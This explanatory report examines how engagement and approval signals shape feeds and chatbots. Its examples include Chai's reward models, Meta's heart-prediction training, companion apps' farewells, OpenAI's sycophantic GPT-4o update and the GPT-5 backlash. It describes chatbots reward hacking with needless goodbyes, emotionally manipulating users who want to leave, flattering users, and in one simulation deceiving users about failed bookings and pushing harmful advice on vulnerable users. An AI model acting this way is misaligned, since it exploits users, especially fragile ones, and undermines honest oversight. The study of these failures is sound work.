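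The trial reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations, but it also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes were mainly responsible for the worse experiences. People may have missed the posts that were replaced, or found the new ones unpleasant.

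Platforms' own experiments have also found little effect on wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions" and surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had kept the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in general wellbeing between the two groups. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes on posts reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% but did not affect wellbeing.

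The average effect of engagement ranking on an individual user over a few months is probably small, but the ranking could still do real harm. An average can hide a larger effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are fine for most viewers but may not be for someone with an eating disorder. In the deactivation experiments, women under 25 seemed to account for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect, although these analyses were exploratory and need repeating. The experiments also change the feeds of scattered individuals, while everyone else keeps posting whatever the usual ranking rewards. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, people might write different posts, and no trial of this design can measure that.

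Small effects also take large studies to detect. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, four times as many as an effect of 0.1, and few chatbot studies come close to that size.

### Ranking by something better

Platforms have tried adding other signals to their rankings. The simplest is a measure of quality, such as a penalty for clickbait. Another is a survey question about a single post, such as "Was this worth your time?" Users answer for only a tiny fraction of the posts they view, so the company trains a model to predict how each user would answer for each post and adds that prediction to the score. The predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that they typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used such surveys, though the Knight-Georgetown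 Institute, a research centre on technology policy, describes their use across the industry as far from pervasive.

In 2024 there was no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Meta has since published two tests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on viewers' answers about how well a video matched their interests. Meta tested it on more than 10 million users. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The table lists these tests with three older cases from Cunningham's review.

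| Change to the ranking | Early effect on use | Later effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
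| Facebook Reels added predicted interest ratings | Engagement up 5.2% | Retention up, by an unpublished amount |
| A video feed added predicted likelihood of returning | Sessions per user up 0.03% in 14 days | Not measured |

In the first three cases, a company that judged by clicks or viewing in the first few weeks would have kept the clickbait and the trashy videos, and lost users or viewing time over the following months or years. This is good evidence that a short test can mislead a company even about its own commercial interests. The evidence that better ranking usually makes up for its early losses is weaker, because the cases come from company statements and leaked documents, and nobody knows how many similar changes lost users for good.

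Neither survey test showed an early drop in engagement. But the tests show only that asking people helps a company predict what they will watch and whether they will return. Bakhshi's question is about returning, so a post that reinforces a habit could score well on it. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks of data can't establish long-term value to users.

Another experiment came closer to measuring benefit. It gave 6,488 people recommendations based on either their actual preferences or their ideal ones, meaning what they would like to prefer. The recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more for the service. In Kleinberg's terms, the researchers asked the reflective self directly. But feeling better off after using a recommender is still an immediate judgement,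 much like a rating given after a conversation.

So a company can often improve on ranking by raw engagement at little or no lasting cost, and in some cases at a profit. In Stray's trial, the alternative feeds increased time spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day, while reducing it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. X's own ranking was evidently not maximizing time spent. Nobody has yet demonstrated a ranking that measurably improves wellbeing.

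### Where chatbots differ

A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. Training can therefore push a chatbot towards whatever wins approval or prolongs the conversation, even if no human has ever talked that way. Some developers have trained chatbots on conversation length, which is the closest equivalent to engagement ranking.

A chatbot also adapts to each person in much finer detail than a feed does. A user may tell a chatbot that they are lonely, and the next reply can respond to that, whereas a feed can at most infer it from their clicks. This could make a chatbot harder to leave than a feed, but it could also make it better at serving what the user wants on reflection. A user can tell a chatbot to be blunter or to stop after half an hour, and it can act on that at once.

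Few people may use a menu for choosing a chatbot's warmth, judging by their use of settings on social media. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes, which 0.72% of people used when they had to turn it on and 35% left on when it was the default. Most users would probably keep a chatbot's default level of warmth, which would leave most of the decision with the developer.

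The emotions also differ. Engagement ranking on Twitter favoured anger, and much of the criticism of it concerns hostility between political groups, whereas a chatbot's warmth is pleasant and mostly private. The Twitter results are a reason to check whether the ratings users give a chatbot match what they want on reflection, but they don't predict whether those ratings would favour too much warmth or too little.

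Chatbots are easier to study than feeds in one respect. A trial that changes the ranking of some people's feeds doesn't change what everyone else posts, so it misses part of what the ranking does. But a trial can change everything a chatbot says to a person, so randomly assigning people to warmer and cooler versions can capture most of the effect on them, if the trial is large and long enough.

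## Chai and Meta AI: chatbots trained on user behaviour and reactions

Chatbot companies can learn from their users much as social media companies do, by recording how long people stay or collecting their reactions. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published an experiment with conversation length in 2023, and Meta published one with heart reactions in 2025. Chai's users talked for longer. Meta's chatbot received more hearts, but it also sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking.

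### Labelling replies by what users did next

Chai's app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. The team started with GPT-J, a language model that was small even by 2023 standards, and fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

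Paying people to compare replies is slow and expensive, so Chai labelled replies automatically. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, for example, every reply in a conversation counted except the last two. The researchers tried values of K from 1 to 8 and found that 2 worked best. They also tried labelling a reply as good if the user hadn't pressed the app's retry button to get a different one.

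Suppose a user who can't sleep the night before an exam opens the app and gets five replies. A 1 means that a reply counts as good, and a 0 means that it doesn't.

| Chatbot's reply | What the user does next | K = 1 | K = 2 | No retry | K = 2 and no retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what is keeping them awake | Answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Offers a cliché about exams | Presses retry, then carries on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
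| 3. Asks which topic worries them most | Answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Suggests a breathing exercise and putting the phone away | Agrees and says goodnight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Wishes them a good night | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth reply is probably the most useful, but with K = 2 it gets the same label as a reply that bored the user into giving up.

Chai then trained a reward model, based on GPT-2, to estimate the probability that a reply's label would be 1, given the reply and the conversation before it. The chatbot generated four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Chai did not use these scores to retrain the chatbot.

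Choosing among drafts can by itself change how a chatbot comes across. If one draft in ten is clingy and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest, sending the top-scoring of four drafts will give users a clingy reply 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34).

### Longer conversations and more returning users

Chai ran A/B tests comparing its chatbot with and without the reward model. According to Irvine and colleagues, the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised 30-day retention by more than 30%. These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would make it 13%.

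The exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain. The largest increase in conversation length in the paper's tables is 51%, and the text has an X in several places where a number should be. But nearly all of the many tests found effects in the same direction, and the retention tests had at least 10,000 new users per group.

One test compared three reward models, each of which predicted something different about the user.

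| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that people wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the true difference could be smaller. Still, conversation length seems to have been a poor guide even to Chai's commercial goal, much as clicks were for YouTube.

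Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the rated replies got four. A reward model trained to predict whether a reply would get four stars had no detectable effect on conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5 points). Models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened conversations by 9–10%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones.

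Engagement also depended on how quickly the chatbot replied, not only on what it said. When Chai delayed each reply by one second, conversations got 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

Irvine and colleagues report no measure of wellbeing, and they don't say whether the selected replies were warmer. Their averages also include only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones can swing an average. In a snapshot of 531,044 conversations from one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2%, or about 6,400, had more than 500. The cutoff makes statistical sense, but it excludes the users among whom unhealthy dependence would be easiest to find.

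Chai again judged chatbots by retention and engagement in a later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which calls such statistics a "meaningful and aligned measure" of a chatbot's quality.

### Predicting hearts

Meta tried a signal of approval instead. Users of Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant, can press and hold on a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict which replies would get a heart.

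They chose hearts because the meaning is clear, Meta has enough users to collect many of them, and people who leave hearts are more likely to come back. Among new users, a rate of leaving hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. The analysis accounted for how much people used Meta AI on the first day, but it doesn't establish that whatever earns hearts also brings people back. People who like the assistant may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

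The link is also very weak for increases of the size seen here. The odds of returning rise by 8% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that get a heart, but ten points is a hundred times the average share. The most successful version of the chatbot raised it from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause people to return, an increase that small would raise the odds by only about 0.02% (1.08^0.0028 ≈ 1.0002). Hearts are a useful proxy for retention only if the replies that get them also please the many people who never leave one. Han and colleagues don't report whether retention rose in their trial.

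P[Love] was good at predicting which replies would get hearts. It scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

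They then trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning on three scores:

total = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × P[Love]

The formula is a simplification because each score had its own set of training prompts. The researchers made three versions of the chatbot, with w set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3. A higher w gives more weight in training to earning hearts and less to being helpful and safe.

### More hearts and needless goodbyes

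Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness and safety results come from separate tests.

| | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

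The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37%. The smaller increase is much less certain, with an interval from under 1% to 19%.

Training for hearts made the chatbot modestly less helpful. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% for the w = 0.1 version and 16% for the w = 0.3 version, but the scores have no natural zero, so the differences between them are more meaningful than the percentages. By the standard formula for reward models, the 0.25 gap between the original chatbot and the w = 0.3 version implies that people judging helpfulness would prefer the original about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the w = 0.1 version about 52% of the time.

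Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. This is unusually direct evidence that training on users' approval makes a chatbot sound warmer. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users may have the most at stake. Meta did not measure whether users felt better afterwards.

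The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often add a heart as they finish a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so P[Love] scored them highly and the chatbot produced more of them. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye every time.

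Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Satisfied people probably say goodbye and leave a heart at about the same time, without the goodbye causing the heart. Han and colleagues suggest counting P[Love] only when a reply is already helpful enough, instead of adding it to the other terms in a sum.

Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Someone who wanted a quick answer might prefer that, but someone who wanted company might feel dismissed.

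### Engagement and approval as different targets

The two targets favour different replies to the sleepless user. If the chatbot wishes them a good night, the conversation ends there, so Chai's label is 0, but the message could well get a heart. If it asks which exam topic worries them most, they answer, so the label is 1, but few people would put a heart on a question like that. Training on Chai's label therefore favours questions over farewells, and training on hearts does the opposite. Neither signal measures whether the user slept or how the exam went, which is what matters for their wellbeing.

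Chai and Meta AI are different products trained with different methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Meta later studied both behaviour and reactions on a single product, the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and another to predict thumbs-ups. In a small study, both models' ratings of which chatbot versions were better largely matched those of Meta's main reward model.

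Even so, the team decided that neither was suitable for reinforcement learning. Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common, which is the same problem Meta had with hearts. Users also tend not to give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks what they mean, so a model trained on thumbs-ups favours long answers over clarifying questions. P[Love] was likewise more useful for comparing chatbots than for training them. It accurately predicted hearts for chatbots that Meta hadn't trained to earn them, but once Meta trained a chatbot on it, the chatbot exploited its errors.

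For its characters, Meta relied mainly on trained raters, who chose the more engaging of two replies. It used the predictions about users only to help select examples for fine-tuning. The team built 15 versions and released eight between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

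Version 12 was the exception. On messages from users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 71% of the time, but active users engaged 2.9% less. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. The characters became warmer as Meta made them more engaging, but it isn't clear how much the warmth contributed to engagement, because the team also changed many other things. For example, it credits much of the gain in version 10 to characters sending pictures without being asked.

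Warmth can also grow without anyone preferring it. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the scores. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation. A slightly effusive chatbot could become more effusive in the same way.

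Nie and colleagues say conversations with the characters centre on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but they report no wellbeing outcome. Their tests also lasted only a week, too short to show much about loneliness or social contact.

A company might learn more from what users write than from whether they write at all. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in the messages people sent after a chatbot's reply, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of this feedback in training improved a model's answers to short test questions, but not to longer and more complex ones. Richer feedback therefore doesn't guarantee better training, even when the goal is ordinary helpfulness.

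### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

When a user says goodbye, their wishes are unusually clear, but a company that wants longer conversations has a reason to ignore them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by reporting that users said goodbye in 12–23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations on some platforms.

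The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and say goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative responses out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
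| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The first five apps together gave 374 manipulative responses out of 1,000, the 37% that the researchers report. Adding Flourish, an app designed to support wellbeing, lowers the figure to 31%.

The definition of manipulation was broad. About a third of the 374 responses only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say innocently. It is harder to excuse the roughly 80 responses in which the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, or the roughly 50 in which it described holding the user back or refusing to let them go. The two judges almost always agreed, which shows only that they applied the definition consistently.

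De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such messages work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six responses at random, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same responses, except that the neutral one was plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

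| Response to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

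All five manipulative responses kept people talking for longer. The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the ratio is so large because people sent very few messages after a neutral farewell. The absolute increase was about three messages and 80 seconds.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a neutral farewell (both groups averaged about 57 out of 100), but they were much more curious (about 68 against 51). This resembles wanting without liking, although momentary curiosity is very different from addiction.

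De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative response. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person told the chatbot it was being a little creepy. An engagement metric would count all of these messages as successes, as would Chai's label with K = 1.

The experiments do not establish the effect on users' lives. Participants were paid to talk to the chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no pressing reason to go. Someone who wants to sleep might leave sooner, and someone attached to a companion might stay much longer. De Freitas and colleagues list the effects of repeated exposure on mental wellbeing as a question for future research.

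The most effective response was also the least risky for the company. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no keener to quit the app. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an interview with Karpas (2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. They seem to resist it better when they do notice. In the abstract of a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity has less effect when people perceive an intention to manipulate them.

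### Did companies design these farewells?

De Freitas tells the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that companies that earn money from engagement are tempted to use the moment of goodbye to delay users or stop them leaving. The audit covers only what the chatbots said, so it can't show that anyone intended this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues sometimes write as if the apps exploit goodbyes on purpose, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or an accident of fine-tuning. They also say they don't know whether designers are aware of how common it is.

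Training on engagement could produce these farewells without anyone asking for them. A gracious goodbye usually ends the conversation, so Chai's method would label it 0. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" usually gets an answer, so it would be labelled 1 if K = 1. A reward model trained on enough examples could learn to score messages like the second one higher, and its developers might never check how it scores farewells.

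Fiction is another possible source. The chatbots on several of these apps play characters, many of them written by users, and language models learn from stories that often feature possessive lovers. A chatbot that describes grabbing someone's arm may be continuing a role-play in the genre's usual style.

The differences between apps don't establish whether optimizing for engagement causes manipulative farewells. Chai had published its work on lengthening conversations two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that had any. Its system may have changed since, but the result fits poorly with the idea that the companies that optimize most for engagement have the most manipulative chatbots. Flourish, which had no manipulative farewells, shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. But it also differs from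 the other apps in several ways, including its focus on mental health and its lack of paid extras, so its design goals may not fully explain the result.

A company could test the effect of training by running the same audit on one chatbot before and after training it for engagement, with the same characters and instructions. The closest published equivalent is Meta's experiment with heart reactions, in which training made the chatbot say goodbye too often.

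## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become too flattering. Meta found the side effects of training on hearts in a controlled trial, but OpenAI found the side effects of training on thumbs-up clicks after releasing the update to hundreds of millions of people.

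OpenAI published a short statement within days and a longer one on 2 May. In November, two New York Times reporters published an account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). The accounts mostly agree, but the employees supplied details OpenAI left out.

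### OpenAI's account

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI describes four kinds of checks before a release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
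| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus replies on topics such as suicide | No problem reported |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether replies seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the release process. The staff who tried the model by hand were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its new tone and style.

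OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good scores and happy users. It released the update, a decision it now calls wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI, the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. A less warm chatbot could do the same, so the episode is mainly about sycophancy. But the model's tone changed along with its tendency to agree, and testers noticed the tone first.

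### What employees told the New York Times

Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them down to the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" but not daily return, which had become an important measure for the product team.

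The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated people in over-the-top language. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but the company chose HH based on the metrics.

Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

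The two accounts differ most over the rollback. OpenAI said it had returned users to a version with more balanced replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The rollback therefore removed the most flattering version but did not fully solve the problem of sycophancy.

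### How the changes combined

OpenAI explained that the new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, can favour agreeable replies. It said that this reward and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the chatbot can answer the question about the cafe honestly or flatteringly. The main reward gives the honest reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6, while a reward trained on thumbs gives them 0.2 and 0.9. Training favours the reply with the higher total:

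total = m × main reward + t × thumbs reward

| Version | m | t | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward added | 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Main reward weakened | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The honest reply wins after either change alone, though only narrowly in the second row, but loses after both. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would therefore not have seen it lose.

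OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights it gave the reward signals. Employees said more simply that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The new reward probably wasn't the whole cause, since GG was already sycophantic without it. OpenAI also says that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

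### Why the A/B test missed the problem

The A/B test found the version that users preferred, as it was designed to, but it couldn't identify excessive flattery as a problem if flattery was part of what they preferred. It also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had just used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if it hasn't improved in any other way. Flattery could plausibly also improve results on different measures, such as which replies users choose and whether they return daily.

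It is less obvious why a version that did well in the test annoyed so many people after its release. Those who complained in public may not have been typical users, or people may tire of flattery when it is repeated. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, favours the second explanation. It says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures from the test, so most users may have liked HH until the rollback.

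In the statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users tire of, but it would do less for someone who remains delighted with a chatbot that is encouraging a delusion. OpenAI later promised to block a release over problems such as sycophancy even when the A/B results look good, which addresses that case more directly.

### Harm to a small minority

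OpenAI later estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The figures count signs in conversations, not harm that ChatGPT caused, and some of these people would have been ill anyway. OpenAI also made the estimates after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they can't show what the April update did. Because the conditions are so rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the figures. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy person in 2,000, that error alone would produce a figure of 0.05%. But mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating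 the risk, because between 5% and 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

Even a large effect on a group this small would barely move an average. In an A/B test with 10,000 people per version, for example, 7 users of the old version and 14 users of the new one might show signs of psychosis or mania. The rate would have doubled, but a difference of 7 could easily be due to chance. If all 14 hated the new version, its approval rate would fall by at most 0.14 percentage points, and if they loved it, approval would rise.

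A test would need roughly 34,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI had enough users to run one. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how common the problem is or whether the chatbot caused it, but they are the sort of event that would not be reflected in an approval rating.

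A company that relied only on average user preference could also have no reason to keep a safeguard. When OpenAI tested a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise danger building up over time, users showed no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with and without it.

### A simulation with 2% vulnerable users

Training on user feedback could also create a problem that affects only vulnerable people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), published before the GPT-4o update, used a simulation to show how this can happen.

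The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In one setting, another language model played users who told the chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to return to a harmful habit, and rated its replies. Most users approved of sound advice, but a vulnerable minority approved when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Each conversation included background on the user, which gave the chatbot clues about whether the user was vulnerable. The researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

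Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most approval because each group gets the reply it rewards. The result held when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored about the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in another task where the chatbot had been lying about failed travel bookings, training with this filter led it to talk people out of booking instead.

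The simulation shows that such targeting is possible, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT does it. The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The chatbot also learned mainly from user approval, whereas OpenAI combines approval with scores for safety and correctness.

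Williams and colleagues nevertheless identify a failure that would be harder to catch than the one in April 2025. HH flattered everybody, so healthy users noticed and complained. If it had flattered only the most fragile 2% of users, the rest would have seen nothing wrong.

### The protest when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. Clinicians later judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the 42% figure is imprecise.

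Many users were furious that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o's warmth had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others complained that the change had disrupted their work. Within days Altman agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers and said that withdrawing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

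*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a campaign are not a random sample of users.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Among posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. The 52% figure comes from only 31 posts, but the difference suggests that people may object to losing a choice as well as a warm chatbot.

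It is hard to say whether the newer models really were less empathetic. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, in 14 emotional scenarios. A language model scored the replies out of 10. The empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored higher for recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat lower for avoiding risky advice (9.28 against 9.70).

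This doesn't prove that users imagined the difference. The researchers instructed every model to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in their default warmth. They also scored the replies with their own company's product and tested the models outside ChatGPT. Users may have been missing GPT-4o's style, which an empathy score could easily fail to capture.

### What the protest is evidence of

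The protest is good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o intensely, but weaker evidence that it was good for them. People can be distressed at losing something that was helping them, something they had come to depend on, or both. In interviews reported in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one user worried about being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and, moments later, complained that GPT-5 had no warmth or compassion.

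Removing a companion may also be harmful in itself. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) examined 30 occasions on which companies changed or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings increased immediately in related Reddit communities. The increases tended to be larger when the change took away more of what sustained the relationship. For several outcomes, they also tended to be larger when the company did less to help people through the change.

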